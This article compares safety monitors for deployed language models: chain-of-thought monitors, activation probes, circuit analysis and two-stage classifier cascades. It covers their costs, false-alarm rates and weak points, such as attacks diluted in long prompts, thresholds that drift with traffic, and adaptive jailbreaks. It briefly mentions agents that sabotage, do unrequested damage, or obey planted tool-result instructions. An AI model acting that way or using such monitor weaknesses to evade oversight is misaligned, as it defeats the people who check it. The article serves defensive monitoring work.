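# Checking every request or auditing a few: chain-of-thought monitors, activation probes and circuit analysis compared

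## What a check on every request requires

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer large language models to the public and inspect the models' behavior for two reasons. Some users ask for help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack. A model working as an agent, running code and calling tools by itself, can also do damage that no user asked for.

Some methods of inspecting a model run automatically on live traffic. A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that flags trouble in another model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads numbers the model has already computed internally. Researchers also study single prompts in depth. Their main tool is the attribution graph, which maps how the model's internal features influenced each other and the output on one prompt.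 An expert then has to interpret the graph. Which of these methods can cover all of a company's traffic depends on how a model produces an answer and how much computation each step takes.

### How a model serves a request

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies the vector by large tables of learned numbers, called parameters, and uses an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token.

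The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel step. ACM Queue explains that how long this step takes determines the wait before the first word of the answer appears. The model then generates one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. JAX's *All About Transformer Inference* describes how the model caches intermediate results for past tokens so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again at every step.

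A simple rule gives the amount of computation. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) for every token it reads or writes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule with a second term for attention:

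operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (context length) × (vector width)

N here leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors. In the standard design N is about 12 × layers × width², so the attention term equals the main term multiplied by context length / (12 × width). For a model with vectors of 10,000 numbers, attention catches up with the rest only at a context of 120,000 tokens, and for an ordinary chat one can ignore it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same two-operations-per-parameter accounting to current reasoning models. A model with 70 billion parameters thus spends about 140 billion operations on each token. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and N then counts the active ones.)

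The rule also gives the cost of any check that is itself a language model. A monitor as large as the model it watches, reading everything that model read and wrote, performs about as many operations as that model did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. The operation count may overstate this cost somewhat, because a monitor that reads a long text and writes a short verdict does most of its computation in the parallel step, which uses the hardware efficiently. An activation probe avoids nearly all of this cost because the served model has already computed the activations, so the company pays only for the probe's own small calculation.

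### Five conditions

A check is deployable at runtime if it can run on every request. To do so, it must use little extra compute per request, add only tolerable delay, produce a verdict without human labour, raise few false alarms, and have access to its signal on all traffic.

Marginal cost is the cost of checking one more request, and fixed cost is the cost of building the check. A check can be high in one and low in the other. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, but a company pays that sum once per training run, while the marginal cost recurs with every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes language-model classifiers that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports that they added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model alone. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*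 (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total means the compute for serving, the reasoning added up to about 19% to everything else. A low marginal cost is therefore not necessarily negligible. OpenAI has accepted a double-digit share at least for a time. It describes starting a new product with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusting the policies as it learns about the risks.

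A check can fit within the compute budget and still be too slow. A probe can produce its score during the forward pass that the user is already waiting for, but a monitor that reasons before it decides has to generate its own tokens one by one. More hardware cannot remove this delay entirely. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies latency as a binding limit on how fast companies can serve a model, even when they are willing to pay more per token.

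Checking every request requires an automatic verdict, meaning an output that software can act on. A probe produces a score, which a threshold converts into a yes or a no. A program can also parse the answer of a language model instructed to classify a conversation. But a person must interpret each attribution graph, so the labour grows with the number of requests. Even with unlimited computation, this would remain true until someone automated the interpretation.

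A method can check a request only if the data and components it needs are available. A chain-of-thought monitor has no reasoning to read when a model answers directly. A probe needs the model's activations, which the company running the model has but customers using it over the internet usually don't. Attribution graphs need additional components that researchers train for each model they study.

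### Inline, asynchronous and offline checks

How strict these conditions are depends on when the result is needed. An inline check can stop a response before it reaches the user or a tool. An asynchronous check also runs automatically on live traffic but reports after the fact. An offline circuit audit, which uses attribution graphs to study selected prompts, is separate from serving users and can take as long as the researchers need.

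OpenAI uses both of the automatic arrangements. Its Safety Reasoner, an internal model that judges content against a written policy, evaluates outputs of the video generator Sora 2 step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some other cases OpenAI runs it asynchronously, so that the user gets a quick response and the company can still intervene. A separate system monitors the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. According to IT Brief UK, it analyses the agents' tool use and internal reasoning within 30 minutes after a session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. That is quick for a review of finished work, though far too slow for a chat reply, and it cannot prevent damage done during the session, such as deleted files.

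Judging inline is also harder, because the monitor has only the beginning of what may become harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 sequences of actions, half of which lead to an unethical act. The monitor gets only the steps before the first openly unethical one. Monitors are scored by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad cases caught. Human annotators averaged 0.907, after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3. The open model Gemma3-27B reached 0.839, and a linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 reached 0.774. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before giving a verdict adds delay, and it mostly lowered their scores, in one case by 0.208.

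In those results, the smallest Qwen3 model had an F1 score of exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is the score a monitor gets by flagging every case when half of them are bad. Such a monitor would be useless on real traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

### Why false alarms decide so much

Any check has two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, calls these the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and notes that too many false alarms can overwhelm human reviewers. Unlike these two rates, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harm is.

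Take an invented example. A service receives 1 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its check has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 90% of harmful requests. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 harmful requests, and it also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, about 1,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct:

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Even if the check found all ten harmful requests, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to about 1%. Reducing the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would help much more, leaving about 10 false alarms and 9 correct flags. False alarms also account for most of the review work. At five minutes per flag, another invented figure, the original 1,009 flags would take about 84 hours to review, so about ten people would have to work full-time on it every day.

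Computer security faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs 1 million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore them. His traffic figures were also assumptions, but the result holds for any check whose target is rare.

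A false positive rate of 0.1% is realistic for a check on a language model, but near the good end of the range. Kramár and colleagues compared probes and language-model classifiers that look for requests to carry out cyberattacks. On short, ordinary prompts, these raised false alarms at rates between 0.1% and 1.88%. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, which resemble attacks, the rates ran from 4.7% to 25.5%. When setting the probes' thresholds, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The figures reported for production systems are comparable or better. The 2025 classifiers for Claude raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million. Their successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500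 per million.

A monitor's catch rate means little without its false positive rate, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) therefore sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags the same number of harmless requests as the model itself refuses, then counts the harmful requests it catches. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

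### Cascades

False alarms do less harm when they lead only to a closer look, as in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens every request and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The average compute per request is then the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of requests escalated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe screens all exchanges and escalates about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier.

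Designs differ in which requests they escalate. The probe for Claude escalates requests that score above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain requests in between to a language model. In both designs, a harmful request that scores low in the first stage never reaches the more accurate second stage. The first stage therefore has to treat too many requests as suspicious rather than too few. OpenAI describes its first stage as small, fast and high-recall, meaning that it misses few harmful requests.

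In the invented traffic above, suppose a second check confirmed all nine true alarms and cleared 99% of the false ones. Reviewers would then face about 19 cases a day instead of 1,009. Real checks may do worse, since a language model may wrongly flag the same harmless requests that a probe does.

### The argument to be tested

These conditions give precise content to a common-sense explanation of how AI companies choose their safety tools. It rests on three premises:

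1. Chain-of-thought monitors are cheap enough to run on every request, and circuit graphs are not.
2. Labs with large products favour monitors over circuit analysis.
3. Serving cost is the reason for that preference.

Even if monitors cost less than circuit analysis and companies prefer them, it takes separate evidence to show that cost is the reason. A company might favour monitors because they find more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. A company might also leave circuit graphs out of its product because they give no automatic verdict, whatever they cost to compute. Activation probes, like circuit analysis, look inside the model, but they cost much less to run than a second language model. A company that cared only about serving cost would therefore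 have reason to choose probes over monitors.

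## Activation probes as misuse classifiers

Probes take little compute to run, so they are an obvious candidate for checking every request. Whether a company can rely on one depends on how often it is wrong on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues tested this in detail with their cyberattack probes, which classify prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Training and running a probe

Training a probe starts with prompts that experts have labelled harmful or harmless. The researchers run each prompt through the deployed model and save every token's activation at one layer. In the Gemini study, this layer was halfway through the model. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model's.

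The simplest probe is linear. It has one learned weight for each number in an activation. To score a token, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, an operation written w·x. A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also has to pool their scores into one. The mean-pooled linear probe takes the average:

f = (1/n) × Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation of token j. A logistic function then turns f, plus a learned constant b, into a number between 0 and 1:

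p = 1 / (1 + e^−(f + b))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log p over the harmful prompts and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones. This pushes p towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on harmless ones. Confident mistakes increase the sum the most. A harmful prompt adds about 0.7 if p = 0.5 and about 4.6 if p = 0.01.

A probe has few parameters and can learn from little data. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that unfold over several turns. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

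The last step is to choose the threshold for p above which the probe flags a prompt. After that, the served model processes each prompt as usual, the probe scores the activations at the chosen layer, and the software compares the score with the threshold.

### Why averaging loses a short attack in a long prompt

Suppose, in an invented example, that each token of an attack scores +10 and each ordinary token scores −1. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 100 ordinary ones has a mean of 4.5, and the probe flags it easily. If the same attack sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is

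(100 × 10 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

A completely harmless prompt scores −1, so no usable threshold separates the two. The Gemini study includes prompts of this length, which the researchers built by combining a short request with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

One remedy is to average over only a few neighbouring tokens at a time. The exponential moving average probe uses the weights of a trained mean-pooled probe, but updates a running average at each token:

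EMAⱼ = α × (w·xⱼ) + (1 − α) × EMAⱼ₋₁

The average starts at 0, and the prompt's score is the highest value it reaches. With α = 0.5, the value used in the study, each token counts half as much as the one after it, and the latest seven tokens carry about 99% of the weight. A long harmless text can no longer dilute an attack, but it contains many more places where a few harmless tokens might score high by accident.

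An attention probe instead learns how much each token should count. A small neural network first converts each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, each with two learned vectors, q and v. The vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines the score it contributes.

f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) × (vₕ·yⱼ) ] / [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

This is still an average, and the exponential is never zero, so every harmless token keeps some weight. If each of the 100 attack tokens above counts a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, they hold 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 10% in the long one.

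The formula looks as if the probe would have to go back over the whole text whenever a new token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. Each head can keep its current average A and the running total of the weights, and update the average with

A_new = A + β × (v·y − A)

where β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The work therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and the probe can discard each activation after using it.

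MultiMax, which the Gemini researchers introduced, drops the average and takes the single highest token score in each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Harmless text cannot dilute this score, but a single misleading token can raise it. As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe for their further experiments that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

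### Results on Gemini traffic

The study tested each probe on nine sets of prompts. Four were harmless: short ordinary prompts, very long ordinary prompts, short security questions that resemble attacks, and longer harmless conversations about security. A typical security question that resembles an attack is how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The other five sets contained attacks, including long prompts, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and prompts written to get past safeguards.

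The researchers deliberately trained the probes on only some of these types. They used no long prompts to train the main probes, and they set thresholds using only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product and those for testing from another. The test prompts were also all about coding, unlike the validation prompts. This makes the test harder than the usual one, in which training and test data come from the same source, and closer to conditions in a real product.

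To set the thresholds, the researchers gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on hard harmless prompts. They accepted occasional mistakes on security questions but wanted almost none on everyday requests. The same weights produce the overall test error. The published totals match this formula, with each rate averaged over its sets:

test error = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 5 × misses + 2 × hard false alarms) / 57

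The table compares several probes with three Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
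| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.76 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe (windows of 10 tokens) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.41 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.42 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, as expected when averaging over so many tokens. The moving average fixed this, but it flagged more than one in eight long ordinary prompts and three quarters of the harmless security conversations, and its overall error was even higher than the mean-pooled probe's. Windows of 10 tokens kept both missed attacks and false positives low.

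The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the two that the researchers took from the search both use something like MultiMax. The final one reached a test error of 2.53%. The search could score its candidates on some long prompts, an advantage that the hand-designed probes lacked. In simulated repeats of the whole training and selection process, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's only 51% of the time, so the evidence doesn't favour either.

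In Kramár and colleagues' own figures, a probe with a test error of 2.50% beat Flash Lite, but Flash and Pro both had lower errors. This contradicts their claim that the probe outperforms all the language models. The selected probe's average false alarm rate on ordinary prompts was about 1%, against 0.5% for Flash, and it missed 16.5% of attacks on average, against 11.5%. It did better than Flash only on the hard harmless prompts, with 9.1% false alarms against 16.9%. Pro missed more attacks than the selected probe, 19.0%, but had a lower error because its false alarm rate on ordinary prompts was only about 0.2%.

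These differences are small enough that changing the weights can reverse them. With a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks, the selected probe has a test error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Probes benefit from the change because the researchers can reset their thresholds for the new weight. A prompted model returned only a yes or a no in this study, so its error rates stayed the same. The researchers first used the lower weight, then raised it because the probes were missing too many attacks. The selected probe missed 29% of attacks on average under the lower weight.

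Some of the test sets were also small. Every reported false alarm rate on the harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the set probably contained 61 conversations. Pro's 13.11% and the selected probe's 11.48% would then differ by one conversation. The results support the claim that a good probe performs about as well as a prompted language model on this task, but they don't show that it is better.

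The study has other limits. It covers only the prompts users send, so it does not show whether a probe can detect a harmful answer while the model is writing it. Its main results cover only cyberattacks, and each probe reads a single layer. None of the probes or language models held up well against attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

### Cost, and a cascade with a language model

The argument for probes is that they are about as accurate as language-model classifiers and cost much less. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their probes at less than one ten-thousandth of that of a language-model classifier. Training is expensive, but only for some designs. The attention probe trained on long prompts had the lowest error of any probe in the table, but its training accounts for the 22-fold cost mentioned earlier. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens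 did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. The windowed probe came close to the same accuracy without training on long prompts.

A cascade that sent Flash only the cases the selected probe was uncertain about had a lower test error than Flash alone, at roughly 1/50 of the cost. Combining a probe with a language model can reduce error in this way if the two make different mistakes. Sending Flash more cases beyond the best point increased the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. Flash also made a better second stage than Pro at every budget, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning.

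The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every prompt cost the same, sending either share would cost more than 1/50 as much as running Flash on everything. The reported saving could still be right if the prompts sent to Flash were mostly short.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They do not report how accurate those probes are in deployment.

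### Probes for high stakes and for sabotage

A request can matter for safety without being malicious. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, which include ordinary requests for medical advice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote and labelled the training examples, and the probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, which GPT-4o also labelled. People who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them.

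The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ × P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 ranks a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one in 91% of such pairs. The probe performed about as well as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using around a millionth of the compute. The largest prompted models performed best.

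Mean pooling worked almost as well as attention here, although it failed on Gemini's long prompts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text, whereas a cyberattack may be confined to one sentence. Their probe still had trouble when the signal was concentrated. Its score fell when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Single words could also cause errors. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

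A small amount of data from the setting where the probe will run helps considerably. As few as 32 labelled examples improved the results, and with more, the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned language models didn't get the same extra examples, so they might have improved as well.

They also built a cascade, which uses a language model to score the prompts whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, the cascade was as accurate as running that model on every prompt, but ran it on only 40% of them. Selecting prompts near the median makes sense on their test data, where half of the cases are high-stakes and the median therefore falls near the boundary between the two classes. In live traffic where high-stakes cases are rare, the median prompt would be an ordinary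 one, so a company would have to choose the uncertain range differently.

Probes can also look for harm that comes from the model itself. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage outperformed every monitor that read only the model's actions, cost a fraction as much to run, and did not need a chain of thought. Such a probe can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs, so it may miss damage that the model doesn't recognise as damage. The paper also found that false alarms could hamper the probes' use in practice.

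### From a good score to a usable alarm

A probe with a high AUROC can still fail at the low false alarm rates needed for live traffic. For example, a probe that scores 5% of harmless prompts above every harmful one and the other 95% below every harmful one has an AUROC of 0.95. But it catches no harmful prompts at any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate under 5%.

A real monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few or no cases at a low false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined four settings. In one, an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B read tool results, some of which contained planted instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions, at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%.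 Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases, but two more could hardly have changed the result.

The threshold itself needs evidence. Suppose that a company collects m harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. If the probe's true false alarm rate at some threshold is 5%, the chance that all m cases fall below that threshold is 0.95^m. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%, the company needs 0.95^m ≤ 0.05. In general, for a maximum rate α and an accepted risk of error δ:

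m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The formula requires 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% rate, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 300,000 for 0.001%. A company with a widely used product has enough traffic for this, but it must also establish that the cases are harmless. Gao's test of agents working in a web browser had only 23 cases for setting the threshold, too few to justify one at either 5% or 10%.

Having too few cases also makes thresholds stricter than necessary. On high-stakes prompts, a monitor that combined activations with the words of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.957. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the positive cases, and its actual false alarm rate was 0.7%. At the threshold set for 10%, it caught 74%, and the actual rate was 2.3%. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting these thresholds, so at the 5% level he had to use the highest score among them. With more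 cases, he could perhaps have justified a lower threshold and caught more positive cases.

Even a well-supported threshold can fail when the traffic changes. In the test with planted instructions, one probe had a false alarm rate of 18.7% at a threshold set to give 10%. Gao calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the cases used to set the threshold resembled those in the test.

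Agents create a further problem because one task can give a monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each check of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks raise at least one false alarm with a probability of

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A false alarm rate that looks acceptable per check can therefore still interrupt a large share of users' tasks. In Gao's test, a task counted as flagged if any of ten separate attempts at it raised an alarm. This is stricter than ordinary use, in which an agent may try only once.

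None of the four settings met Gao's full requirements for a valid alarm. He does not conclude that probes fail in general, and two of his tests were too small to support that conclusion. On the high-stakes prompts, a classifier using only the words caught 38% of the positive cases at the 5% level, and adding activations raised that rate by 26 percentage points. Saving the activations added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time.

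Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from the text it reads. If another monitor has all of that text, the activations add no information about the request. An ideal text classifier could then do at least as well as any probe, but in practice a probe can still beat a particular classifier.

A trained probe can remain useful after a company updates its model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares base models from four families with two successors, one trained for reasoning and one for following instructions. Probes trained on the base models to detect harmful requests ranked prompts about as well on the successors, even though the relevant direction in the activations had turned by up to 35 degrees. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on a separate set of prompts the probes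 flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The researchers advise anyone who deploys such a probe to reset its threshold and measure its false alarms on their own data.

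## Two-stage classifiers in production

Anthropic uses an activation probe as the first stage of a classifier system for Claude. It chose this design after building several others that cost more to run. Its researchers published the relative cost of each design, which shows in some detail how serving cost shaped the safeguard.

The system defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field such as chemical or biological weapons. A novice would need detailed answers to many such questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful.

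### The first generation

The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. The training examples were based on a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The sample rules for chemistry permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model wrote conversations of both kinds, and the researchers translated and rephrased them to add variety. To cover a new danger, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

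One classifier read the user's prompt, and a second read the model's answer. After every token, the second classifier updated a score predicting whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the software stopped the answer once the score passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading a harmless reply before the model had finished it.

Anthropic built the classifiers in an early prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. The prototype was far too strict for a real product, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours testing it, by the researchers' estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak.

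The researchers then built classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. In automated tests, these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They added an estimated 23.7% to compute, based on token costs for a random sample of real queries. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but with rules that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

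Anthropic's 2025 paper described the system as viable for deployment. But within a year, a team that included several of the same people wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added compute and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. This is direct evidence that the added compute mattered, but it doesn't show that compute alone would have been a problem, because the researchers also named refusals.

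### Four systems and their costs

The 2026 paper compares four systems. The researchers set the compute used by their own version of the older design at 100 and measured the others against it. They also paid outside testers to attack each system with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

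| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

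The last-generation system used a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 to check prompts and a smaller one to check answers. The smaller classifier checked each answer without the question, although some answers can be recognised as harmful only in context. The exchange classifier fixed this by checking each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cut the rate of vulnerabilities by more than half, but it increased compute by 50% because a Haiku-sized model now had to process every answer. The researchers adopted this design because it worked better, then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed.

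Their next system was a cascade. A model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every exchange and escalated about 10% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Compared with running the larger classifier on everything, this costs

1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

The smaller model accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, which is the share the researchers report.

The relative cost fell from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4, but the cascade explains only part of this. If 27.8 is 43% of the cost of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic, that classifier alone would cost about 64. Moving from the old exchange classifier to the new one would then have cut the cost by a factor of 2.3, and adding the cascade would have cut it by another 2.3. The researchers attribute a factor of three to the updated classifier. By either estimate, the updated classifier cut the cost by at least as large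 a factor as the cascade did.

Most of the remaining cost now came from screening traffic with the smaller model. In the production system, a linear probe does that job. The probe reads the activations of every layer, so for each token it needs about 2 × layers × vector width operations. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 377,000 operations, while even a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and that classifier accounts for nearly all of the cost:

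0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5

This matches the reported figure, so the published numbers fit together well.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

A probe that screens answers as the model writes them has to score every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If an exchange becomes harmful only in its last paragraph, every token before that paragraph is still labeled "harmful". The researchers changed the usual training method in two ways to deal with this.

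They first smoothed the scores. If zₜ is the probe's score at token t, training uses the average of the latest M scores:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) × (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)

With the chosen value of M = 16, one misleading token has little effect. On live traffic, the software uses an exponential moving average instead, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

They also changed how much each token counts in training. The loss for an exchange with label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each token:

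loss = Σₜ wₜ × cross-entropy(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the sums over s and t run over the same tokens. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

In an invented exchange of 100 tokens, the probe gives 90 tokens a smoothed score of −5 and the other 10 a score of +3. The 10 high-scoring tokens receive 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only about 0.06, because the probe gave the harmful part a high score. With equal weights, the loss would be about 4.5, and training would push up the probe's scores on the harmless opening as well. Many harmless exchanges start the same way, so the probe would end up giving all of them uncertain scores.

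If the same exchange is harmless, those 10 tokens are a false alarm, and the weighted loss is about 3.0, compared with 0.3 under equal weights. A heavy penalty makes sense because a single flag can interrupt the whole answer.

The researchers tested the method on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about dangerous weapons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most. Using all layers also lowered the share, to about 1.4%. The probe beat the smaller language-model classifier and almost matched the one built from Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

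Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone. Their rankings of the attack attempts were less similar than those of two language-model classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. The researchers tuned the weights on the same data they used to report the result, which probably overstates the combination's performance a little, but simple averaging worked nearly as well.

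The production system combines the two scores for every escalated exchange:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier therefore can't simply overrule the probe. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0, another invented figure, and the probe gives 2. If the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system still refuses. If the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 and the answer goes through.

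### Reading the savings and the refusal rates

The researchers' headline saving of 40 times compares the production system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four: 150 / 3.5 ≈ 43. Compared with the last-generation system, the saving is about 29 times. If that system added 23.7% to the compute for serving the model, the production system would add

0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

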